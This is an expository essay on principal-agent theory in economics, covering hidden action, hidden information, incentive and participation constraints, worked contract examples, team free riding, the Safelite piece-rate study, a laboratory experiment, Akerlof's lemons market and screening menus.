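# Hidden action and hidden information in principal-agent economics, and what changes when the parties understand each other poorly

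## Delegation and what the hired party can hide

Principal-agent theory, also called agency theory, is the economics of delegation. One party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do a task. The agent's choices affect them both, their interests differ to some degree, and the agent does or knows things that the principal cannot observe. Economists use the theory to explain arrangements that look odd in a simple model of trade at fixed prices, such as a health insurer that makes patients pay part of each bill, or a landlord who takes a share of the harvest instead of a fixed rent.

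Adam Smith described this problem in 1776, long before economists had a theory of it. He wrote about French tenants who farmed with the landlord's cattle and split the produce with him. The landlords complained that these tenants kept using the cattle to haul goods, because the tenants did not have to share those earnings. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, quote the passage as a typical case of an agent doing something that the principal cannot see.

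Formal models came two centuries later. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined an agency relationship as one in which one party acts for, or on behalf of, another in some domain of decisions. His examples included the state and the governed as well as employer and employee. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, applied the terms more broadly. A driver who damages someone else's car is an agent in his sense, because the driver chooses how much care to take, and the owner of the damaged car is the principal. Arrow conceded that this is an odd use of language, but it shows the structure these models share, in which one party's choice has consequences for another.

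### The order of moves

In these models, a contract is a rule, set in advance, that bases the agent's pay on what the principal will be able to observe.

1. The principal offers a contract.
2. The agent accepts or refuses it.
3. An agent who has accepted chooses an action.
4. An outcome follows, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance.
5. The principal pays what the contract prescribes for that outcome.

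The agent can only accept or refuse the principal's offer, a restriction that Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, calls a modelling convenience. It doesn't have to give the principal all the bargaining power, because an agent who refuses still has other uses for the time. An economist can model an agent in a strong position by raising the value of those alternatives.

Chance, which enters at the fourth step, is essential to keeping the action hidden. Arrow pointed out that if the outcome depended on the action alone, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. A landlord who sees only a poor harvest can't tell whether the tenant was idle or the summer was dry.

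### Hidden action and hidden information

Hidden action is anything the agent does after signing that the principal cannot observe. For example, someone who has bought theft insurance may stop locking the door. The insurer and the customer knew the same things when they signed, but afterwards only the customer knows how careful he is being.

Hidden information is what one party knows and the other does not by the time they sign a contract. Some buyers of life insurance have reason to expect an early death, and the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. If it charges everyone the same premium, high-risk customers buy more cover and low-risk customers buy less. Economists call the private fact, here the customer's risk of dying young, the agent's type. The informed party can also be the seller, as in George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers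 do not.

Employment mixes hidden action and hidden information. A firm whose salesman brings in few orders cannot tell whether he is lazy, unsuited to the work or unlucky. Rasmusen separates the two problems by keeping the same employer and worker and changing only who knows what. If the employer knows the worker's ability but cannot see his effort, the problem is hidden action. If the worker knows his own ability from the start and the employer does not, the problem is hidden information. In an awkward case between the two, neither knows the worker's ability at first, and the worker discovers it on the job.

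Arrow coined the terms "hidden action" and "hidden information". Economists had been using "moral hazard" for the first and "adverse selection" for the second, and he objected that both terms came from insurance and fitted only special cases. Moral hazard, for example, originally referred to the way fire insurance dulls caution and can even encourage arson. The old names survived, and the two pairs match well enough except when the agent learns something while doing the job. Arrow counts such discoveries as hidden information, which means the principal may watch a decision being made and still not know whether it was the right one. Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, credit Arrow with the names but put only what the agent knows before signing under adverse selection, and both unseen actions and later discoveries under moral hazard. Rasmusen gives later discoveries a category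 of their own and admits that not everyone recognises it.

The sections below follow the division by timing, as does *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025), a recent review of the field. The sections also avoid calling hidden information "adverse selection", because, as Laffont and Martimort point out in passing, adverse selection is a possible consequence of hidden information and so a poor name for it.

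### Why a secret needs a conflict, and a conflict a secret

Suppose first that the principal and the agent want exactly the same thing. The agent may know much that the principal does not, but will use it just as the principal would. Economists studied this case as team theory before they took up incentives. In team theory, the members of a firm have different information but share one objective. The remaining problem is to coordinate by deciding who should tell what to whom.

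Ross asked when pay alone could produce such agreement. In his model the agent has no distaste for effort, and the two parties can disagree only about which risks are worth taking. Some fee schedules give them the same attitude to risky payoffs, so the agent always picks the act the principal most wants. But a schedule can do this and also share the risk efficiently only for a limited class of preferences, and for that class the fee is a fixed sum plus a constant share of the payoff.

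Full agreement on aims removes the incentive problem between principal and agent, but not the harm that comes from one party failing to understand what the other has in mind. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives a toy case in which the principal picks a number and both parties win a prize if the agent guesses it. Their interests don't conflict, but the agent will probably guess wrong.

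Now suppose that interests conflict but nothing is hidden. In an example from Rasmusen, a worker who puts in effort e produces output worth 100 × ln(1 + e) and gets utility ln(w) − e² from a wage w, so each additional unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last. The worker could get a utility of 3 elsewhere. The employer's best plan is an effort of about 0.77, which yields output of about 57 and requires a wage of about 37, leaving the employer roughly 20. The employer can get that effort with a forcing contract, which pays 37 for exactly 0.77 and nothing for any other level. The worker still dislikes effort, but the conflict causes no loss beyond the wage that the effort would have required anyway.

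Ross noted that a fee that depends directly on the act can always force the agent to take a particular act, and that the theory then loses much of its interest. Laffont and Martimort reach the same result for types, showing that a principal who knows the agent's costs does as well by delegating as by doing the job personally at those costs. Agency cost is what the principal loses compared with this benchmark, in which nothing is hidden.

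The benchmark depends on enforcement as well as on observation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call a variable verifiable if the parties can write an enforceable contract on it. A homeowner and a builder may both see that a wall is crooked, but if no court could establish it, a clause requiring straight walls is worth little. Laffont and Martimort treat nonverifiability as a third kind of information problem, separate from hidden action and hidden information. For the other two, they assume a benevolent court that enforces whatever the contract contains. Hart and Holmstrom are uneasy about that assumption because it divides clauses into those that cost nothing to enforce and those that can't be enforced at any cost, a division they call artificial.

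### The two constraints

A party's expected utility is the average of its utilities from all possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. A risk-averse party prefers a guaranteed sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, for instance a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

A contract must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the contract be worth at least as much to the agent as refusing it. Older papers call this "individual rationality", a phrase Arrow thought readers would easily misinterpret. The incentive constraint requires that the agent prefer the intended action, or the contract meant for the agent's type, to every alternative.

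For hidden action, let s(x) be the pay when the outcome is x, u the agent's utility from money, c(a) the cost to the agent of taking action a, and ū the utility of the agent's best alternative. E[ · | a] stands for the average over outcomes when the agent takes action a. If the principal wants action a, the contract must satisfy:

Participation: E[u(s(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ ū

Incentive: E[u(s(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | a′] − c(a′), for every other action a′

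Under a flat wage, s(x) is the same for every outcome, so the pay terms on the two sides of the incentive constraint cancel, leaving c(a) ≤ c(a′). Only the action that is least costly to the agent satisfies this. To get a more demanding action, the principal must let pay vary with the outcome, which exposes the agent to risk. The problem in designing the optimal wage contract is deciding how much of that risk is worth imposing.

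For hidden information, let the type θ be the agent's cost of producing one unit, and suppose the principal offers a menu in which the contract meant for type θ pays t(θ) for a quantity q(θ). With the agent's alternative set at zero, the constraints become:

Participation: t(θ) − θq(θ) ≥ 0, for every type θ

Incentive: t(θ) − θq(θ) ≥ t(θ′) − θq(θ′), for every type θ and every other type θ′

Suppose an agent's unit cost is either $2 or $3. A principal who could see the cost might buy 10 units from a low-cost agent for $20 or 6 units from a high-cost agent for $18, and either agent would just break even. If the cost is private and the principal offers both contracts, the low-cost agent takes the second one, spends $12 making the 6 units and keeps $6, so the menu violates the incentive constraint. To buy the same quantity from each type, the principal has to pay the low-cost agent at least $6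 above cost. This surplus is an information rent, which the agent keeps because its type is private.

The principal's problem is to find the contract that leaves the principal best off among all those that satisfy both constraints.

### What the standard models take for granted

The parties must know a good deal about each other to write down either constraint, let alone solve it. The standard theory assumes the following.

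- The principal knows the agent's preferences, which means how the agent values money and risk and what each action costs the agent.
- The principal knows every action open to the agent and, where types matter, every possible type and how common it is. The only gap is which action this agent has taken, or which type this agent is.
- The agent knows how each action changes the odds of each outcome, and the principal holds the same view of those odds.
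- Each side foresees the other's best reply. The agent finds the best action under any contract on offer, and the principal, who moves first, has already worked out what that action will be.
- All this is common knowledge. Both parties know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

These are strong assumptions, and economists who use them say so. Laffont and Martimort describe both parties as fully rational. Hart and Holmstrom assume that the principal and agent agree on the technology, the probabilities and the agent's utility and costs. They point out that the principal therefore knows which action the agent will take without being able to see it, which newcomers tend to find strange. Bonuses and penalties serve to motivate the agent, not to reveal what the agent did. An employer in such a model who withholds a bonus after a bad year knows that the worker tried hard, but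 withholds it because the worker would not have tried under a more forgiving rule.

The assumptions are also hard to reconcile with the reasons people delegate. Arrow observed that a patient goes to a physician because the physician knows more. Laffont and Martimort list the principal's limited ability to cope with complex problems among the motives for hiring an agent. A few pages later, they assume the same principal can anticipate the agent's response and optimise over every available contract.

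Ross's 1973 solution requires the principal to know completely how the agent would respond to any fee. Ross noted that a principal who lacked this knowledge could, at least formally, treat the response as one more uncertain quantity. This helps a principal who is unsure which of several known responses to expect, but it offers little to one who has never thought of the response the agent actually makes, or who confidently expects the wrong one.

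Management researchers sometimes list different assumptions for agency theory. Zhang and Papagiannidis, for example, include bounded rationality, a limited capacity to foresee contingencies, even in the theory's formal branch. This seems inconsistent with the formal models, because the constraints above don't limit what either party can foresee or compute. Bounded rationality fits better with Oliver Williamson's institutional economics, which uses limited foresight to explain why contracts have gaps.

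The next two sections keep all of these assumptions to show how much trouble hidden actions and hidden types cause when the parties understand each other perfectly. Later sections relax them one at a time.

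## Hidden action when both sides understand the job

In the mid-1970s James Mirrlees gave the hidden-action problem the form that economists still use. He treated the agent as choosing between probability distributions over outcomes, so hard work makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The principal looks for the action a and the pay rule s(x) that give the highest average of x − s(x), the outcome minus the agent's pay, subject to the participation and incentive constraints. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, used this model to work out the best pay rule and what information it should depend on.

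Many early solutions used a shortcut that Mirrlees showed is generally invalid. The incentive constraint requires the intended action to be at least as good for the agent as every alternative. This is awkward to handle, so economists required only that a tiny change in effort not benefit the agent. But an agent who gains nothing by working slightly less may still gain a lot by not working at all. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Hart and Grossman, 1983) proposed the safer method of finding the cheapest contract that would produce each action and then comparing the actions.

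### A worked contract

Suppose a firm hires a salesperson to win an order worth 25. The chance of winning it is 0.8 if the salesperson makes an effort and 0.4 otherwise. The salesperson's utility is the square root of the wage, minus 1 if they make the effort. Another job would give them a utility of 2. The square root makes the salesperson risk-averse, because each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The firm is risk-neutral, so it cares only about its average profit.

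If the firm can see the effort, it can require it and pay a flat wage of 9, since √9 − 1 = 2. Expected revenue is 20 and profit is 11. Without effort, a wage of 4 would be enough, but expected revenue would fall to 10 and profit to 6, so the firm wants the effort.

If the firm can't see the effort, a flat wage of 9 fails. The salesperson takes the money, does nothing and enjoys a utility of 3 instead of 2. Pay has to depend on the result. Let g be the salesperson's utility from the wage after success and b the utility from the wage after failure. The constraints are:

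Incentive: 0.8g + 0.2b − 1 ≥ 0.4g + 0.6b, which simplifies to g − b ≥ 2.5

Participation: 0.8g + 0.2b − 1 ≥ 2

A wider gap than necessary would expose the salesperson to extra risk, and the firm would have to pay for it. The cheapest contract therefore makes the gap exactly 2.5 and leaves the salesperson with exactly 2, which gives b = 1 and g = 3.5. Squaring these gives a wage of 1 after failure and 12.25 after success. The expected wage is 0.8 × 12.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 10, so the firm's profit is 10 and the agency cost is 1.

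The firm pays 1 more on average, but the salesperson is no better off than before, because they value a gamble that pays 10 on average only as much as a certain 9. With square-root utility, the agency cost equals the variance of the utility from pay, which here is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1. If half the gap in utility were enough to motivate the salesperson, the cost would be only a quarter as large.

The loss can also make the firm stop trying to induce effort. If the order were worth only 14, the firm's profit would be 2.2 with visible effort, 1.2 with hidden effort and 1.6 with no effort. If effort were hidden, the firm would therefore offer a flat wage of 4 and accept the lower chance of success.

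Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives three special cases in which hidden action does no harm. In the first, the job involves no uncertainty. In the second, the agent is risk-neutral and can pay a fixed fee to keep the whole outcome, which gives the agent every reason to work. In the third, some bad outcomes are possible only if the agent was idle, so the principal can threaten a severe penalty for them that an agent who works will never suffer.

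### Paying for evidence

Most jobs have more than two possible outcomes. Let H be the action the principal wants and L the easier one, and let f_H(x) and f_L(x) be the probabilities of outcome x under each. The best pay rule satisfies:

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here u′ is the extra utility from one more unit of money, and the positive numbers λ and μ measure how much the participation and incentive constraints cost the principal. The likelihood ratio f_L/f_H compares how likely the same outcome is under the two actions. Because 1/u′ rises with pay, the agent earns more for outcomes that are relatively unlikely without effort.

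In the salesperson's contract, λ is 6 and μ is 2. Success is half as likely without effort, so the right-hand side is 6 + 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 7 after success. Failure is three times as likely without effort, so the right-hand side is 6 + 2 × (1 − 3) = 2 after failure. With square-root utility, 1/u′ is twice the square root of the wage, so the wages are again 12.25 and 1. Pay falls much further below 9 after failure than it rises above 9 after success, because failure is stronger evidence about effort.

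The best contract can therefore pay the agent less for a better result. Suppose output clusters around a low figure in bad years and a high figure in good years. A result somewhat below the high cluster suggests a good year and an idle agent. Holmstrom shows that the agent may be paid less for it than for a lower result that suggests a bad year and hard work. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that higher output is always better evidence of effort.

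The same reasoning determines what else a contract should depend on. According to the informativeness principle, which Holmstrom and Steven Shavell both published in 1979, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the outcome does not. Even a very unreliable signal can be worth using.

Suppose a manager looks in on the salesperson once and reports "busy" or "idle", and that this report is correct only 60 per cent of the time. The best contract would then pay these wages:

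| | Report: busy | Report: idle |
|---|---|---|
| Order won | 12.25 | 10.16 |
| Order lost | 5.06 | 0.14 |

The expected wage falls from 10 to 9.75, so a report only slightly better than a coin toss removes a quarter of the agency cost. A purely random report would be worthless, because it would add risk without providing any information about effort.

Holmstrom's 1979 paper applies this principle to a repairman who is responsible for some parts of a machine and not others. If an inspector can tell which part broke, the repairman should earn more when he was not responsible for that part. The paper also explains why accident insurance has deductibles, fixed sums the customer pays towards any claim. If care affects the chance of an accident but not its size, the amount of damage provides no further evidence about care. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a deductible and cover the rest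 of the loss.

The principle tests whether a signal has any value, not whether it is worth its cost. It also assumes that the principal and agent agree on how effort changes the odds. A later section shows what happens when the agent is mistaken about this. Even when they agree, basing pay on a good signal can distort other decisions. Comparing executives with their rivals filters out luck that affects a whole industry, but the lecture warns against removing all the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because they should consider those prices when they invest.

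### An agent who cannot pay for failure

Limited liability, like risk aversion, can make hidden action costly. It means that the agent can lose only so much, for example because wages cannot be negative. Suppose the salesperson is now risk-neutral, effort still costs 1, and the alternative is worth 0. If the firm could see the effort, it would pay 1.

When effort is hidden, the firm pays a bonus after success and nothing after failure. The salesperson will make the effort only if 0.8 × bonus − 1 ≥ 0.4 × bonus, so the bonus must be at least 2.5. At that bonus, the expected payment is 2, and the salesperson keeps a rent of 1 after the cost of effort. If wages could be negative, the firm could recover this rent by paying 1.5 after success and charging 1 after failure, which keeps the gap at 2.5 but lowers the expected payment to 1.

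The agency cost is 1, as it was with the risk-averse salesperson, but this time the salesperson receives what the firm loses. Waste occurs only if the rent deters the firm from paying for worthwhile effort. If the order were worth 4, effort would raise expected revenue by 1.6 at a cost of 1, but the firm would earn 1.2 by paying the bonus and 1.6 by not offering it.

*Asymmetric information*, in CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes a similar rent in ordinary employment. An employer who can't check effort continuously pays more than workers could get elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if they are fired for shirking. The high wage also leaves some people involuntarily unemployed. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Principals and Agents*, call the workers' surplus an enforcement rent. In their models, this rent persists under perfect competition, and principals hold power over the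 agents who receive it.

### Why pay often rises in a straight line

The general formula explains real contracts poorly. Piece rates and commissions pay the same amount for every extra unit, whereas the best rule in the formula changes shape with the probabilities. The mismatch is even worse in an example from Mirrlees, where output is effort plus a random error that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The principal can do almost as well as if effort were visible by paying a flat wage unless output is disastrously low, and imposing a terrible punishment if it is. Under a bell curve, extremely low output is overwhelming evidence of idleness, so an agent who works will almost never be punished. This scheme works only if there is no limit to how severe the punishment can be.

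In 1987 Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom traced the problem to the assumption that the agent chooses effort just once. In practice, a salesperson who sees from the orders so far that this month's target is already met, or is out of reach, may hold back sales for next month. A linear contract removes the reason to do this because it pays the same for the next sale regardless of how many came before. In their model the agent adjusts effort over time, and the best contract is linear in total output. The result requires that the agent's attitude to risk does not change with wealth and that the cost of effort is financial.

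A linear contract pays αx + β, where α is the agent's share of output and β a fixed sum. The agent works until the cost of a little more effort equals α. The best share is:

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the random error, and c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. If effort e costs e²/2, then c″ is 1, and if rσ² is also 1, the agent should receive half of any extra output. If the variance triples, the share falls to a quarter. Economists also defend linear contracts as protection for a principal who doesn't know all of the agent's options (discussed in a later section).

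### Jobs with more than one task

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why many firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers would respond to a bonus. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a principal can usually measure some better than others.

Suppose the salesperson divides the working day between selling, which the firm can count exactly, and looking after the firm's reputation, which it can barely measure. With a commission on sales, the salesperson gives up income by spending time on reputation. If the firm needs both and the salesperson has no preference between them, the firm has to reward them equally, or the salesperson will neglect whichever pays less. If the firm can't measure reputation, the best commission on sales is therefore zero. This assumes that the salesperson will do some work without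 a commission, which is reasonable if people find some work pleasant.

A measure can also reward the wrong activity. Suppose the firm values only useful work, but its measure counts padding just as much, and doing an amount e of either costs the agent e²/2. At a piece rate of α, the agent does α of each, and the total gain after the agent's costs is α − α². If the measure counted only useful work, the best rate would be 1. Here that rate reduces the gain to zero, and the best rate is one half.

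Holmstrom's lecture gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank. The bank gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmstrom considers the damage to its reputation a much greater loss. The case fits the model, although a scandal chosen after the event can't show how often strong incentives go wrong. Multitasking may also help explain why the use of piece rates in manufacturing has declined in recent decades, a trend that Helper, Kleiner and Wang describe.

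### Teams

When several agents produce something together, the principal may see only their joint output. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that a partnership that divides all its output among its members will suffer from free riding, even without uncertainty.

Suppose two partners produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and effort e again costs e²/2. Their combined gain after costs is highest, at 1, when each supplies an effort of 1. But if they split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces and therefore stops at an effort of 1/2, which reduces the combined gain to 0.75. Changing the shares doesn't solve this, because each partner would need to receive the full value of any extra output, and they can't both have it.

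An outsider can solve the problem by taking the output when it falls short. Suppose each partner receives 1 if output reaches 2, and otherwise the outsider keeps everything. If one partner supplies an effort of 1, it is worthwhile for the other to do the same. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for separating ownership from labour, because an owner would enforce penalties that the partners would be tempted to cancel among themselves. But the scheme depends on what the partners expect of each other, since neither will work if each thinks the other will do nothing.

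Holmstrom's remedy also relies on the partners being risk-neutral. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that it does not generally work for risk-averse teams. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low, so no outsider is needed to take the money.

Free riding seems to be costly in practice. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* fits an agency model to the payroll records of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams. Profits under the bonus system fell short of what full information would have allowed, and incentive problems and free riding accounted for two-thirds of the shortfall. The other third arose because the bonus was simpler in form than the best contract in the model.

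### Piece rates at Safelite

The best-known field study of these ideas concerns Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. During 1994 and 1995 it gradually moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate that averaged $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers over 19 months. Most of them worked under both systems, so he could compare the same people before and after the change.

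The average installer fitted 2.69 windows a day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates. Lazear first put the increase at 36 per cent after adjusting for the month and year. The published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 2000), gives 44 per cent. Most of the difference probably arises because the earlier figure is a change of 0.36 in the logarithm of output, which is an increase of about 43 per cent.

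According to the 1996 paper, the same installers produced about 20 per cent more than they had on hourly wages. The rest of the increase came from Safelite becoming better at attracting and keeping productive workers. An individual installer's pay rose by about 10 per cent, so workers and the company shared the gain. Safelite protected quality by making installers replace faulty windscreens in their own time and pay for the glass.

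The study is strong evidence that workers respond to pay as the incentive constraint requires. It is a weak test of the trade-off between incentives and risk, because Safelite's computers recorded every window and the guarantee protected installers from bad weeks. Profits rose after the change, and Lazear concluded that the company had apparently been using the wrong pay system. This conflicts with the standard model, because a principal who knew everything the model assumes would have switched already.

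### A laboratory test

Field data rarely show what the principal couldn't see, so Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, created hidden action in a laboratory with 754 students in Cologne. Each principal negotiated one contract anonymously with an agent. If they failed to agree, each received 5. If they agreed, the agent could make an effort at a cost of 4, which gave the principal a 5/6 chance of earning 26 instead of 14.

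Hoppe and Schmitz varied whether the contract could specify effort, whether pay could depend on the outcome, and whether the principal and agent could exchange messages. The table shows the share of pairs in which the agent chose high effort.

| | Hidden effort | Enforceable effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pay can depend on outcome, no messages | 61% | 81% |
| Pay can depend on outcome, messages | 81% | 87% |
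| Flat pay only, no messages | 6% | 70% |
| Flat pay only, messages | 40% | 65% |

For risk-neutral players, the theory predicts high effort in every version except those with hidden effort and flat pay. The most common choice matched this prediction in all eight versions. Agents also responded to the incentive constraint, which here required the wage after success to be at least 4.8 higher than the wage after failure. In the version where effort was hidden, pay could depend on the outcome, and messages weren't allowed, 27 of the 32 agents whose contracts met this condition chose high effort, compared with 1 of the other 11.

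The results departed most clearly from theory when effort was hidden and pay was flat. Messages raised the rate of high effort from 6 to 40 per cent, though in theory they should have made no difference, since an agent on a flat wage always earns more by doing nothing. Pairs who could write to each other also agreed on higher wages, and about two-thirds of the conversations that led to high effort contained a promise. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that agents felt guilty about breaking their word. Such guilt would discourage shirking, and the standard model leaves it out.

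Messages also helped when pay could depend on the outcome, even though a good contract already gave the agent a reason to work. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute this to principals who were unsure whether the agent had understood the contract. Without messages, the most common contract paid 15 after success and 7 after failure, which would split the money equally if the agent did nothing. With messages, the most common failure wage rose to 9, and agents often explained that working was in their own interest. However, of the 15 agents without messages who accepted a contract and made no effort, 10 had negotiated contracts that gave them no financial reason to work.

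## Hidden information when both sides understand the bargain

Hidden information can prevent a sale that would benefit both buyer and seller. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (an American term for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) showed how this happens with used cars. In his example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows the quality of a particular car.

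At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The cars on offer then have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them. At any price p, the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. If owners knew as little about quality as buyers, all the cars could sell at a price between 1 and 1.5, and Akerlof puts the gain at half a unit of utility per car.

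Buyers stay away because they work out what an owner's willingness to sell reveals about the car. The average car is worth 1.5 to them, so a buyer who considered only that average would pay 1.

Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. As premiums rise, healthier people drop out, which raises the average cost of insuring those who stay. In a 1956 survey, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. The difference fits his account but doesn't prove it, since most medical insurance was group cover linked to employment and many older people had stopped working.

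### When no trade is the only outcome

Samuelson (1984), in *Bargaining under asymmetric information*, identified how severe the problem must be to rule out trade altogether. Murooka and Yamashita (2021), in *Optimal Trade Mechanisms with Adverse Selection and Inferential Mistakes*, state the condition for a good that is worth v to the seller and αv to the buyer, where α is greater than 1. No trade is the only feasible outcome if, for every price p above zero:

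α × E[v | v ≤ p] < p

The left-hand side is the good's expected value to the buyer, given that the seller would accept p. If v is spread evenly from zero upwards, its average among willing sellers is p/2, and the condition becomes α < 2. Akerlof's buyers have an α of 1.5, so the condition holds. With an α of 2 or more, a buyer could offer the highest valuation held by any seller and trade with everyone.

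The result covers every possible set of trading rules, including those that offer sellers of better goods a higher price but a lower chance of a sale. Murooka and Yamashita (2020), in *A Note on Adverse Selection and Bounded Rationality*, give a short proof. Let v range evenly from 0 to 1, and let q(v) be the chance that a seller of type v makes a sale. Sellers are tempted to exaggerate v. To remove the temptation, the rules must leave a seller of type v a profit of at least ∫ q(z)dz, taken from v to 1. Across all sellers, this profit averages out to the average of v × q(v), which is as much as the goods sold were worth to the sellers in the first place. The buyer therefore has to cover that value twice, and gets at most:

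∫ (α − 2) v q(v) dv, taken from 0 to 1

If α is below 2, this is negative unless q(v) is zero for almost every type. Trade can resume if some buyers don't make the inference, but only at a loss to buyers, as a later section explains.

### How much trade survives

Many markets with hidden quality shrink without disappearing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) illustrates this with two qualities of car. Suppose a bad car is worth 2 to its owner and 4 to a buyer, while a good one is worth 8 and 10. If half the cars are good, the average car is worth 7 to a buyer. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so only bad cars sell. If three-quarters are good, the average is 8.5 and every car can sell at a price just above 8.

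Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Muthoo and Mutuswami, in *Imperfect Competition and Efficiency in Lemons Markets*, found that such markets generally remain inefficient however many traders they have. Adding sellers beyond a certain number makes the best achievable outcome worse relative to the ideal if there is only one buyer, bad goods are common, and good ones offer larger gains from trade.

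A wider gap in knowledge between sellers and buyers does not always reduce trade. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, showed that better-informed sellers make buyers more wary but may also change how many goods sellers offer, so trade can rise or fall. Making the sellers' information public increases trade, as long as demand falls when the price rises.

Hidden information can eliminate most of the gains from trade even when bad news is rare. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) gives an example in which a seller learns only whether an item's quality is below some threshold, then names a price. In one equilibrium, buyers treat any realistic offer as a sign of bad news, so sellers with good news keep their items. If one item in ten is below the threshold, the market then achieves less than 1 per cent of the possible gains. Other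 equilibria in the same example do much better, so buyers' expectations can matter as much as sellers' information.

A buyer's suspicion can also keep prices down. *Lemonade from Lemons* (Kartik and Zhong, 2019) describes a seller who knows whether a good has the lowest possible value to the buyer, when the buyer doesn't know this. If the buyer would take any price increase as a sign of the lowest value, the seller has to keep the price low. Under some conditions, the buyer then gets the entire gain from trade.

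### Screening with a menu

A principal can draw out hidden information by offering several contracts and letting the agent choose, which economists call screening. Suppose the principal values a quantity q at 10q − q²/2, and the agent's unit cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability.

If the principal knows the cost, it does best by buying until one more unit is worth what it costs to make. An extra unit is worth 10 − q, so the principal buys 9 units from a low-cost agent for 9, or 8 units from a high-cost agent for 16. The principal's average gain is 36.25.

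If only the agent knows the cost, these contracts fail for the same reason as in the earlier example with costs of $2 and $3: the low-cost agent would take the high-cost agent's contract. If the high-cost agent supplies q_H units and just breaks even, the low-cost agent could earn 1 on each of those units, and so must receive an information rent of q_H. With q_L for the low-cost agent's quantity, the principal maximises:

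½[10q_L − q_L²/2 − q_L − q_H] + ½[10q_H − q_H²/2 − 2q_H]

The best q_L satisfies 10 − q_L = 1, so it remains 9. The best q_H satisfies 10 − q_H = 2 + 1, so it is 7, because each unit bought from the high-cost agent costs 2 to make and adds 1 to the low-cost agent's rent. The principal offers two contracts, 9 units for 16 and 7 units for 14. The low-cost agent earns 7 from either contract and, by assumption, picks the intended one. The high-cost agent breaks even on 7 units and would lose 2 by supplying 9.

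| | Low-cost agent | High-cost agent | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs known | 9 units for 9 | 8 units for 16 | 36.25 |
| Costs private, same quantities | 9 units for 17 | 8 units for 16 | 32.25 |
| Costs private, best menu | 9 units for 16 | 7 units for 14 | 32.50 |
| Costs private, one contract for both | 8 units for 16 | 8 units for 16 | 32.00 |

The principal distorts only the high-cost agent's output because the low-cost agent would want the high-cost agent's contract, but not the reverse. Reducing the quantity in that contract from 8 to 7 loses the principal 0.5 when the agent has high costs and saves 1 in rent when the agent has low costs. Reducing it again, from 7 to 6, would lose 1.5 and save only 1. Reducing the low-cost agent's output would save no rent, because the high-cost agent doesn't want that contract.

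The agency cost of 3.75 consists of 3.5 in average rent, which goes to the agent, and 0.25 for the value of the output the principal gives up. The distortion grows when low-cost agents are more common, because the principal then pays the rent more often. If 80 per cent of agents have low costs, the high-cost contract shrinks to 4 units. If at least eight-ninths do, the principal buys nothing from high-cost agents and pays no rent.

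The menu works only if the principal can commit to it. Once an agent has chosen 7 units, the principal knows that its unit cost is 2. An eighth unit would be worth 2.5 to the principal, so both would gain by adding it. But a low-cost agent who expected the principal to add the unit would have a reason to pretend to have high costs.

Insurers can screen customers in a similar way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's model, in which competing insurers offer full cover at a high premium or partial cover, with a deductible, at a low one. High-risk customers choose full cover because they are more likely to have to pay the deductible. The distortion here affects low-risk customers, who would like full cover at a premium that reflects their own risk but can't get it because high-risk customers would buy that policy too.

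### The revelation principle

The revelation principle shows that the principal in the procurement example would not do better by replacing the menu with something more elaborate, such as several rounds of haggling. Any outcome that a set of rules can produce in equilibrium can also be produced by a direct mechanism. In a direct mechanism, agents report their types, a fixed rule turns the reports into quantities and payments, and each agent does best by reporting truthfully. Muthoo and Mutuswami use the principle to find the best possible outcome in a lemons market without examining every way of organising the market.

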